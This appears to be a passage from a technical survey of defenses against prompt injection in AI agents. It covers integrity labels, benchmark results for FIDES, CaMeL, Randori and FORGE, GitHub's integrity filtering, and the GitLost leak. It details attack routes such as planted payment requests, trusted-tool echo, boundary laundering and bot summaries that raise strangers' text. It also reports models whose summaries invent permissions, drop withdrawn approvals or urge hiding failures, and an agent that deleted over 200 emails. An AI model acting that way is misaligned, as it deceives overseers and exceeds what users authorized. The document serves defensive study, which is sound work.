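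The arithmetic explains why repetition didn't help. If a fact has only two possible values, a statement with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.2, the factor is 0.25, so each repetition of a false value makes that value less likely. At 0.5, the factor is 1 and repetition has no effect. Above 0.5, each repetition makes the value more likely, and the protection did fail once the channel's trust level exceeded about 0.55.

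Singh then sent the same false statements through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. The attack succeeded in 100% of trials when the tool's output received the tool's own trust level, and the success rate returned to 0% when the output kept the low level of its original source. Louck's rules also guard against this trusted-tool echo. The trust levels were equally accurate in both tests, and the difference came entirely from whether the content kept its source's label after passing through the tool.

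A summarizer can be such a tool. If the program gives the Northfield summary the trust level of the in-house model that wrote it, assigning trust levels carefully elsewhere in the memory won't help. Singh assigned all the levels by hand in artificial tests and left tracking labels through real tools to future work, so the results demonstrate the principle, not a finished defense. In those tests, average accuracy also fell from 100% to 54% when a true correction arrived on a channel with a trust level of 0.3, because the cap limits honest and dishonest sources alike.

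### Authority that no source gave

In all the cases so far, an attacker supplied the false approval or fact, but a summarizer can also invent a permission or rule by itself. According to *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), OpenAI described such cases from its own training runs in two 2026 reports. *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries* covers summaries in which a model wrote instructions to itself. In one case, the model that continued the work obeyed task restrictions that its predecessor had made up. *Encouraging deception in compaction summaries* describes summaries with instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged these in 2.15% of the compaction summaries from one model's training and 0.27% from another's, and reported that better grading during training lowered the rate in later runs.

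Chu looked for similar errors in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on artificial office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger that recorded which actions were allowed, so a program or a reader could check the summary against it. On new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that the ledger didn't support. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. These are probably underestimates, because two AI readers examined only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged. In a sample that Chu also read, human and AI readers often disagreed, and the humans found more errors.

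To find out whether the invented sentences changed anything, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and reran the next stage with those sentences replaced by neutral filler. In the test Chu had specified in advance, replacing invented restrictions had no significant effect. The agent requested confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the filler (p = 0.58). In a follow-up on new tasks, the count fell from 121 to 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027), but the drop came mostly from one model and disappeared in some reasonable variations of the analysis. Replacing the restrictions may have had no clear effect because most of them arose after the agent had asked about the wrong target and been refused, and removing the sentence gave the next agent no information about which target was right.

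False permissions seemed to matter more. In one recurring case, a manager approved an action and later withdrew the approval, but the summarizer left out the withdrawal. Replacing sentences that gave false permission lowered unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Chu pooled these runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

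Changing the agent's instructions had a clearer effect. The original instructions stated that some actions need approval. Chu rewrote this to state that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need it. On new tasks, unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries, while requests for necessary approvals hardly changed. Many of the invented rules had apparently started as guesses prompted by the vague original wording.

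Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, found far higher rates when permissions changed over time. In one of their cases, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later restricts this to lunches. An entry in the company's purchasing software then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The entry grants no permission, but the model that maintains the agent's memory treats it as a wider one. The agent then orders $6,000 of refreshments. The case involves no attacker, and every text comes from inside the company.

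Seven models maintained memories in tests covering purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, and two other models acted on them. These are the averages over the three fields:

| How the memory was made | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
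| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

A model that updates a memory step by step has only the previous memory and the newest messages, so it can't check an old permission against the original text. In some errors, such as the catering case, the model misread a restatement as a new permission. In others, it failed to store a valid change, so a withdrawn permission stayed in place. Cerruti and colleagues mention a real incident of the second kind from February 2026, in which an email agent's owner had told it to ask before acting. The agent lost that instruction during compaction and deleted more than 200 messages.

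With step-by-step structured records, the memory wrongly marked up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests as authorized. When it did, the acting model carried out the request in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the model carried out the request in 1 of 390 trials. Both acting models had handled every request correctly when they had accurate memories, so the failures weren't due to a general inability to handle such requests.

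These errors reveal a gap in the low-water-mark rule. If every source of a summary is trusted, the summary gets a high level, even if the summarizer invented a permission. Counting the model itself as an input of the lowest level, as Hu and colleagues do, would close the gap, but the memory's owner would have to approve what the model writes. Checking only the cited sources isn't enough. When Cerruti and colleagues kept only the records that cited people with the right to give permission, the memory still authorized 5.4% of unauthorized requests, because a record can cite the right manager but misstate what the manager allowed. The filter also deleted many valid permissions, and the share of legitimate requests carried out fell from 93.1% to 53.2%.

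Rebuilding the memory from the full history worked better but used up to three times as much input, and its benefit could disappear quickly. In a small test on purchasing, the agent carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the last rebuild came after the misleading restatements, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. An agent about to spend money would therefore do better to check the original permission than to rely on a recently rebuilt memory.

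## Benchmark tests of agents that enforce labels

If the program around an agent checks labels before each action, it can stop a bad payment even when the agent's memory or a summary is wrong. It will also stop some payments the user wanted. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on the AgentDojo benchmark.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. It also has attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to a certain account, which are planted in text that the agent reads during the task. The benchmark pairs each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 cases in the first version and 949 in a later one. Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes,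 because an injection could fool a model acting as judge. The benchmark measures the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted researchers to add attacks aimed at each new defense, but most of the results below come from fixed attacks.

### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

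Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. In the security tests, which used GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner without policy checks. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21. Some attacks still succeeded because the planner could open a variable and obey its contents. When policy checks were added, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspecting them. One flaw they found is that the scoring can count a tool call as a success even if the policy blocked it.

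These are the shares of tasks completed without attacks, averaged over the four settings:

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Under enforcement, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. But with o1 it completed 23 points fewer tasks than the unprotected planner, which is the relevant comparison for a designer deciding whether to enforce labels at all. Part of that loss comes from the extra work of handling variables. With the checks off, handling variables lowered task completion by 24 points with GPT-4o but only 6.3 with o1, which used the variables more reliably. Models have improved a lot since then, so this part of the loss may now be smaller.

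In these tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The designer of a real system couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know in advance where attacks will appear. In one task, the user asks the agent to change their password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the planner but showed it their amounts, which were labeled trusted, and the planner changed the password because one amount was high. The sender of an incoming transfer chooses its amount, so the amount would have been untrusted if labels were based on who could influence a value.

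The tests also used the looser of the two payment policies that Costa and colleagues discuss. This policy ignores the label on the account number and could let the Northfield payment through. The attacks in these tests gave the agent instructions, so the result of zero doesn't measure that risk.

### Why enforcement blocks legitimate tasks

Enforcement reduces task completion most when the right next step depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether an agent could choose its tool calls without seeing any of their results. If it can, FIDES should ideally be able to complete the task under their policies.

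| Setting | Tasks with steps that don't depend on results | Tasks completed by FIDES with o1 and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 95.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90.0% | 68.0% |
| Bank | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 54.3% |

In the bank and Slack settings, FIDES was already close to this limit, so a better model would gain little under the same policies. The larger gaps in the office and travel settings point to planning errors. The bank result may be partly luck, since planners sometimes completed a task by guessing.

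In one Slack task, an agent can do what the user asks without reading untrusted text. The user asks it to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. The planner sees only variable names in place of the channel names and messages, but it can count the messages. It finds an empty channel and passes the variable holding that channel's name to the tool that adds members. Untrusted text can't redirect the planner, but an outsider who can post messages could still change the count.

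Several bank tasks can't work this way because they require the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions, such as scheduling a payment or changing an address. Reading the file lowers the agent's integrity level, so FIDES blocks the action, as Costa and colleagues intended. To complete the task, the agent would have to ask the user to approve the action.

Such tasks may be more common outside AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (2026) adds tasks in which outside text contains instructions that help the user, and reports that nearly all defenses with near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks struggled. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open, and counts only 18 as fully specified. It also cites AgentDyn's results for CaMeL, which completed no tasks and let no attacks through with any model tested. An agent that does nothing is safe from these attacks,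 so a security score means little without a score for usefulness. CaMeL needs detailed policies written for each set of tasks, so its failure to complete any may partly reflect the policies it had.

### CaMeL and the LLMbda agent

Scores for CaMeL vary widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on only the bank tasks, using newer models. With policy checks, it completed 18 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 18 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. Without them, it completed 32 and 34, respectively, so the checks cut the number of completed runs by nearly half. A particularly large share of the bank tasks depend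 on untrusted text, which may explain much of the difference from 77%. There are also only 16 distinct bank tasks, and the 95% interval for the 18-of-48 success rate runs from about 11% to 64%.

LLMbda is a small programming language in which every value has a label. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that, if a program raises no labels, changing untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of its trusted results. The theorem doesn't cover whether the program finishes, but unlike the proof for FIDES, it covers influence on which steps an agent takes. Their agent, Randori, writes its plan as LLMbda code. It first debugs the code in an artificial environment until it runs, so error messages caused by real untrusted data can't shape the plan.

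With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs. In about two thirds of those 1,296 runs, the attack needed a tool the plan would never call, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. The other 423 runs tested the labels more directly, and they included both successful attacks.

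Both successes involved the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced its contents with a false payment request. Randori's planner can write endorsements into its code before it sees any outside data, and here it had endorsed whatever the file would say. Although the attacker couldn't trigger the endorsement, replacing the file let them choose the content it covered. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's ability to endorse, the attack failed. Completed runs also fell, from 36 to 30 with Qwen and from 31 to 26 with MiMo.

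Some of Randori's usefulness therefore comes from a model raising labels without anyone checking the payment details. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, so its higher completion rate isn't directly comparable with CaMeL's. This same false payment request was one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. Garby and colleagues see such cases as a limit of all defenses based on information flow. A strict policy can stop the false request, but it also blocks genuine requests from the same kind of file.

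Their reruns also show why CaMeL needs its policy checks. Without them, 5 of 622 completed security runs ended in a successful attack, compared with none of 588 with them. In two of the five, the task was to follow a file's instructions exactly, and CaMeL's planner had written a loop that could call any tool named in the file. Although the plan was fixed in advance, the file's contents still determined the actions. Garby and colleagues also found a laundering error in CaMeL's code that made an untrusted value trusted when it was inserted into text.

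### Checking each argument

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records what each message and tool call may depend on and checks actions against written rules. In a test with secret files, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarize and email an outside document that contained an order to send secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent obeyed the order in all five runs when its only protection was a prompt against leaks. Palumbo and colleagues then had FORGE enforce two information-flow policies, one of them with the agent at two clearance levels. In each of these three setups, no secrets leaked in five runs, and the agent still completed a harmless summary task every time.

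The other policy blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data could have influenced it. This rule blocks the email whatever the model does, provided that FORGE intercepts every action and records every dependency, so the case for it doesn't depend on the five runs, which would be far too few to judge a filter. The rule wouldn't stop the Northfield payment, because that payment doesn't send sensitive data to anyone.

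Palumbo and colleagues also compared policies by running GPT-4o on AgentDojo. In every condition below, the program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Enforcement | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's rules for each action and argument | 62.5% | 0.2% |

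Palumbo and colleagues got the 33.2% by applying FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, so it isn't a score for FIDES itself. Their setup is closer to Costa and colleagues' basic planner with checks, which completed 41.9% of tasks. FORGE's rules check whether the user requested an action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The agent can therefore read a web page and still pay a supplier whose details are on file. This recovers many legitimate tasks, but the page may still influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes.

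*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checks that require separate authority for each sensitive argument and for the decision to act. For example, an agent may take the path of a file that needs repair from an error log, but the log may not determine which tool the agent uses or whether the repair is approved. Even a tool name copied from a trusted list counts as untrusted if the log prompted the choice. In 400 coding episodes, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no action that got past the checks.

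### An adaptive test without labels

Narisetty and colleagues warn that near-zero scores on fixed attacks once made filters look strong too. They propose adaptive tests for several defenses that enforce rules outside the model, including CaMeL. But they attacked only Progent, which checks tool calls against privilege rules and doesn't track integrity labels.

Narisetty and colleagues targeted the model that updates Progent's rules as the agent reads tool results. They planted text that presented the harmful action as a routine step someone had already authorized, hoping the model would permit it. The attack didn't break Progent. Compared with a standard attack, its success rate fell from 10.8% to 4.2% on Slack tasks and rose from 1.9% to 3.7% on bank tasks, a difference that may be noise. They suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the result may reflect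 the attack's weakness more than Progent's strength. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

This experiment can't show whether a label-based defense would fail because of its rule, its initial labels or its policy. In the other tests, Randori's two failures came from endorsements that its policy allowed, and CaMeL's error with inserted text was in the code that passes labels along. Initial labels are a risk in FIDES because, according to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

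### Summaries passed between protected agents

AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, so it can't test whether a label survives when one agent passes a summary to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarize the records, then put the summary into its request to a notification agent.

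CaMeL had treated the records and the summary as untrusted until then, but the notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction. Its planner read the planted order and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if it has at least one source of untrusted data and each agent can use one tool's result in its next call.

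Their remedy divides each request into a trusted message and a set of labeled variables. The receiving planner reads only the message. The program rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the summary has to be passed as a variable. To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked cases with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and none when labels were passed between agents. Every successful attack on the separate copies used boundary laundering. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because AgentDojo's attacks weren't written to exploit this weakness.

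On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, separate copies of CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Passing labels between agents lowered it by only another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with those two models. These tests had no policies on tool arguments, so the figures don't include the kind of blocking that halved CaMeL's usefulness in the banking tests.

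In these benchmarks, one group of researchers controls all the agents and tools, so the results don't show whether separate companies' systems would preserve labels when they exchange data.

AgentDojo also rarely tests false content, because most of its attacks try to make an agent do something. One exception, in the travel tasks, tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. FIDES doesn't block this attack, but it keeps a low-integrity label on the text, and a program could show that label to the user. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude preventing misleading summaries from its goals. The attack most like the Northfield page in these tests is the false payment request in the bank task, which was the only attack that got past Randori.

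## Integrity levels in deployed systems

GitHub, Microsoft's site for hosting software projects, applies integrity levels to text that strangers write. Its Agentic Workflows let a project's maintainers describe a job in ordinary language, such as sorting new bug reports, and have an AI agent do it whenever a chosen event occurs. Anyone with an account can file a bug report on a public project, so these agents often read untrusted content. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a filter that looks for malicious wording needs constant adjustment because attackers learn to rephrase. GitHub therefore adds a second filter that depends only on who wrote a text and who has reviewed it.

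### How an item gets its level

A project keeps its files in a repository. Outsiders report problems in issues and propose changes in pull requests, and maintainers merge the changes they accept into the project's main version. A gateway program between the agent and GitHub's data gives each item one of five levels. GitHub lists them from highest to lowest:

| Level | Items at this level |
|---|---|
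| merged | Merged pull requests and changes in the main version, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by owners, members, collaborators and recognized bots; pull requests made from within a public repository; everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Items by everyone else, including people with no history in the project |
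| blocked | Items by users on the workflow's blocked list |

A workflow can set its minimum at any level except blocked. When the agent requests data, the gateway removes items below the minimum before they reach the model, and it logs each removal. Public repositories have had a default minimum of approved since 17 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). Private repositories have no default minimum. GitHub suggests approved or merged for agents that change code, and unapproved for agents that sort community reports. An agent that looks for spam can run at the none level if someone reviews its output.

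The levels depend on who holds an account and what a reviewer checked, and both can mislead. An employee can paste a customer's email into an issue in a private repository, where everything ranks as approved. Narisetty and colleagues pointed out the same gap in designs that trust whatever a user enters. A maintainer who merges a spelling correction has checked a change to the files, but the top level also covers the author's description of the pull request. GitHub Next warns that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, whatever the attacker posts from it still ranks as approved.

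### Endorsement and refusal

Maintainers can endorse an outsider's item by attaching a tag, such as "human-reviewed". (GitHub calls these tags labels.) GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* sets out how the gateway computes an item's final level:

1. It works out a base level from the author, the merge status and whether the repository is private.
2. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is blocked.
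3. Otherwise, if the item has a refusal tag, the level is none.
4. Otherwise, if the author is on a list of trusted users or the item has an approval tag, the level is max(base, approved).
5. Otherwise, the base level stands.

An approval therefore never lowers a merged item, and a refusal overrides an approval. Maintainers can also turn on reactions as a signal. A thumbs-up or heart then raises an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to none, even if the item also has a thumbs-up or heart.

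By default, the gateway counts reactions only from owners, members and collaborators. The published steps for tags include no check on who added them. This could matter because agents that sort issues often add tags, and one of GitHub Next's examples uses "triaged" as an approval tag. If a sorting agent could add that tag, a stranger might write an issue that gets the agent to add it, which would raise the stranger's exact words to the approved level. Such a setup would fail Louck's test for malleability. Maintainers can avoid this by reserving approval tags for people.

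The steps also don't check that an endorsed item still matches the text the maintainer read. GitHub lets people edit their own issues, so an author could add an instruction after the approval. Louck's and PerMIT's approvals are safer in this respect because they cover only the exact value the user confirmed.

Refusal tags also do not apply to the setup steps that some workflows run before the agent starts. The program that filters those steps enforces the minimum but ignores tags and blocked users, so a setup step could read a refused item and pass it to the agent.

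### A fixed level for each run

GitHub's filter works like Biba's strict policy. A run whose minimum level is "approved" reads only items at that level or above, so its own level never has to drop. This avoids the downward drift in levels that made LOMAC awkward, but the agent can't use a stranger's bug report until a maintainer endorses it.

The levels apply only to data from GitHub's own server, so an agent with a minimum level of "approved" could still read the Northfield page through another tool if the project's firewall allowed that site.

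GitHub's *Under the hood* describes further defenses. The agent has read-only access and can only request changes. After it finishes, a separate program rejects any kind of request the maintainers haven't allowed, limits how many requests the agent can make, and removes secrets and unwanted links. An injection that gets past the filter can therefore cause only the kinds of change the maintainers allowed.

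### Memory in separate branches

Agents can save notes in cached memory, a set of files that later runs can read. GitHub separated this memory by level on 29 March, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026) of 30 March. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the memory has one branch, or separate line of saved versions, for each level from merged down to none. A run saves its notes in the branch for its own minimum level and can read that branch and any higher one. (The March update describes the reading direction backwards.) A run at none can read all notes, as a table in GitHub's *Cache Memory* shows, but only other runs at none can read what it writes.

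This gives summaries the right level. If an agent running at the "none" level reads a stranger's issue and saves a note about it, an agent running at "approved" never sees the note, however harmless it looks. A note's level depends on what the run was able to read, so a note from a "none" run stays at "none" even if that run read only merged code.

GitHub also discards old memory when maintainers change certain settings, because notes taken under a loose policy might be unsafe under a strict one. The memory's identifier includes a short code computed from the minimum integrity level, the permitted repositories and the blocked users. The code doesn't reflect the list of trusted users or the approval tags, so if maintainers remove someone from the trusted list without blocking them, notes based on that person's text can remain in the approved branch.

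The specification has a weaker rule for files saved before memory was separated into branches. If the gateway's setup program finds a memory without branches, it imports the files into the merged branch, although the specification acknowledges that they have no record of integrity. This would launder a note that an agent once took from a stranger's issue by giving it the highest level. Importing the files at the level none would have been safer. Few such files should have survived, because GitHub expects the first run after an upgrade to start with an empty memory, and its caches last seven days by default.

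### A bot's summary of a stranger's issue

Text that an agent posts publicly gets its level instead from the account it is posted under. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, lists github-actions among the recognized bots that rank as approved. GitHub's automation uses this account to post text such as the *Integrity Filtering Audit* (2026), an automated report. Maintainers can add bots to the gateway's built-in trusted list but can't remove any.

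Suppose a stranger opens an issue claiming that a project no longer builds because a software library has changed its name. The new name belongs to a package that the stranger controls. A sorting agent with a minimum integrity level of `none` reads the issue and posts a short, accurate summary as `github-actions`. A coding agent with a minimum level of `approved` can't read the issue, but it can read the summary because the gateway sets a comment's level by its author. The false package name therefore reaches the coding agent, even though its settings were meant to keep strangers' text out.

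| Text | Level under GitHub's published rules | Level under the low-water-mark rule |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's issue | none | none |
| The sorting agent's note in cached memory | none | none |
| The sorting agent's public summary | approved | none |
| The coding agent's pull request | approved | none |
| The same pull request after a maintainer merges it | merged | merged, by endorsement |

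None of the gateway's published steps lowers the integrity level of a bot's text to match what the bot read. This is a deduction from the rules, not a reported attack, and GitHub's software may have a check that the rules don't mention. As with the Slack message that lost its FIDES label, the cause would be that a comment has no field for an integrity level, so the next reader has to infer one from the sender. GitHub adds a footer linking to the run that wrote the comment, but the steps for computing levels don't use it.

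GitHub recommends that workflows at none make no direct changes on the site, which blocks part of this route. However, it also recommends running the sorting agent at unapproved, letting it post comments, and having stricter coding agents depend on its work. With those settings, text from a past or first-time contributor could still rise from unapproved to approved.

The other defenses would limit the damage. The program that checks outgoing comments removes suspicious links, but it would leave in a plausible package name. If the maintainers allow the coding agent only to open pull requests, one of them still has to accept the change, and a careful reviewer might look up the package.

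Maintainers could also prevent the rise with existing settings. The sorting agent could post its summary as a new issue with a fixed tag, and the coding agent's workflow could treat that tag as a refusal, which would lower the summary's integrity to none. Blocking github-actions in the coding agent's workflow should work too, but it would hide everything else the bot posts.

### Filter counts and the GitLost disclosure

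GitHub uses the filter in the project that develops Agentic Workflows, and the records are public. GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) for 13 May counted 23 items that the gateway removed because their integrity level was too low. Of these, 21 came from requests to list issues and 2 from searches. The report attributes the concentration of removals that day to a sorting run that encountered several issues from unapproved contributors.

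These were not necessarily attacks, since an honest bug report from a newcomer counts the same as an injection. The records are also too incomplete to calculate a rate. The April audit looked at about 3,300 runs, which covered only 3.5 hours of the day because GitHub's interface limits how many records it returns. Only two of those runs had the filter data the audit needed.

In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentic Workflows (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the attacked workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and text, could post a comment, and had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

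Noma wrote its issue as a request from a vice president of sales, as The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes. It included a question about the contents of a private repository's README, or introductory file. The agent fetched the file and posted its text publicly on the issue. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a safeguard that an attacker could get past with the right wording.

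Integrity filtering could have stopped this attack under some settings. A stranger's issue has the integrity level "none", so a gateway with a minimum level of "approved" would have removed it from any data the agent requested. The attack may have worked because the workflow had a lower minimum or ran an older version, because the issue's text reached the agent with the event that started the run, or because the account that posted the issue ranked higher than a stranger's.

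An agent that answers strangers has to read their issues, so raising the minimum integrity level would defeat the workflow's purpose. Confidentiality controls are the better protection in that case. GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracks the flow of private data but doesn't yet block it. By default, the agent can read every repository its credentials allow. Maintainers can restrict it to public repositories, which would have kept the README out of reach regardless of who wrote the issue.

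### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental version of FIDES that enforces both integrity and confidentiality labels. As Microsoft describes it, each piece of content is labeled trusted or untrusted, and also public, private or "user identity", which covers credentials and personal data. Combined content is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and it takes the most confidential label among its parts.

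Microsoft's main example resembles GitLost. A stranger writes an issue instructing an agent to open a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The agent may open the file, but its contents have a private label and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the program blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. The same rule would have stopped the GitLost comment if the developer had labeled the private files and the comment tool correctly.

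Developers have to supply most of this information. For each tool that brings in data, they label its results, either item by item or for the whole tool. For each tool that has effects, they declare whether it may run after untrusted content has entered the context window and how confidential that context may be. In Microsoft's example, the tool that opens files has no declaration about running after untrusted content, and it still runs after the agent has read the stranger's issue. A payment tool that a developer forgot to restrict might run too.

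Narisetty and colleagues reported that FIDES as deployed trusts unlabeled data. Microsoft's documentation gives that default for content in general, but makes a tool's unlabeled results untrusted by default. It also describes another rule, under which an undeclared tool's result takes the combined label of its inputs. If a tool fetches a web page from a trusted address, the default for tool results would make the page untrusted, but the rule about inputs would make it trusted. A developer can avoid this conflict by declaring every tool that brings in outside data.

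The rule about inputs correctly keeps a summary of untrusted text untrusted. A declaration could do harm because it overrides the input labels. If a developer declared an in-house summarizer a trusted source, its summary of the Northfield page would be labeled trusted. This is the trusted-tool echo that Louck and Singh tested. Microsoft advises developers to use such declarations for tools that introduce data, not for tools that transform it.

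Label creep remains a problem. Once an untrusted item enters the context window, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that item. Microsoft is considering per-message labels and what it calls "compaction-aware label decay". If this means that the untrusted label fades when the agent summarizes its history, the system would treat any untrusted content kept in the summary as trusted.

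When the program asks for approval, the user sees which tool it stopped and which label caused the block. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and plans to explain the reasons better. For the Northfield payment, the bookkeeper would also need to see that the account number came from a stranger's page. PerMIT's gate is designed to show this.

### What makers claim for a separate reading model

As in the original FIDES design, Microsoft's framework by default hides untrusted tool results from the main model, which can have a quarantined model summarize them. Microsoft calls the result a "sanitized summary" but still labels it untrusted. Microsoft therefore claims that summarizing lowers the risk, but not that it raises the integrity level.

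Microsoft's sample configuration uses GPT-4o-mini to summarize untrusted content, and that model forwarded every planted instruction in Wang's two-agent relay. A weak summarizer does less damage in Microsoft's design than in one without labels, because the program checks the summary's label before a restricted tool runs.

Microsoft argues that "the main model can't be fooled by text it never reads". This is true of the page's own words, but a false account number in the summary can still mislead the main model if it reads the summary. The separate step also has drawbacks, since it requires a second model call and the agent has to work from a summary.

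Anthropic is more cautious about the similar step in Claude Code's web-fetch tool, presenting that step as one safeguard among several. But Hu and colleagues observed that Claude Code doesn't track where tool results came from. If the small model passes on a false fact, a later check has no integrity label to use.

### Injections on real websites

The benefit of a reading model depends partly on how many pages contain injections. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. The true number is higher, because the search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and pages that show their instructions only to AI agents.

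After adding pages from two more sources, the researchers had collected 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce junk. The most common one was a request for random numbers. Others were meant to detect bots or to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 157 were meant to make a system run harmful commands, and 13 to extract secrets.

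To measure how often models follow injections, the researchers had 13 models summarize 100 pages, each containing a different injection. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
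| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The last column weakens the case for giving models the full HTML code. Many pages in that form were too long for a model's context window, and a failure to answer isn't evidence of resistance. But these failures don't explain the whole difference. Counting only usable answers raises the rate for HTML to just 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. Snapshots caused few failures and also had a low rate, so they look like the best choice for summarizing untrusted pages.

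Small models followed injections in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for commercial models whose code isn't public. The higher rate is a drawback for products that give web pages to a small model to save money. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

Together, the figures suggest that a model reading random pages as plain text would follow an injection about once in 3 million pages. An agent with access to money faces a different risk, because an attacker can write a page for the searches that agent is likely to make. The study covered only instructions, so it does not estimate how many pages contain false facts like the Northfield account number.

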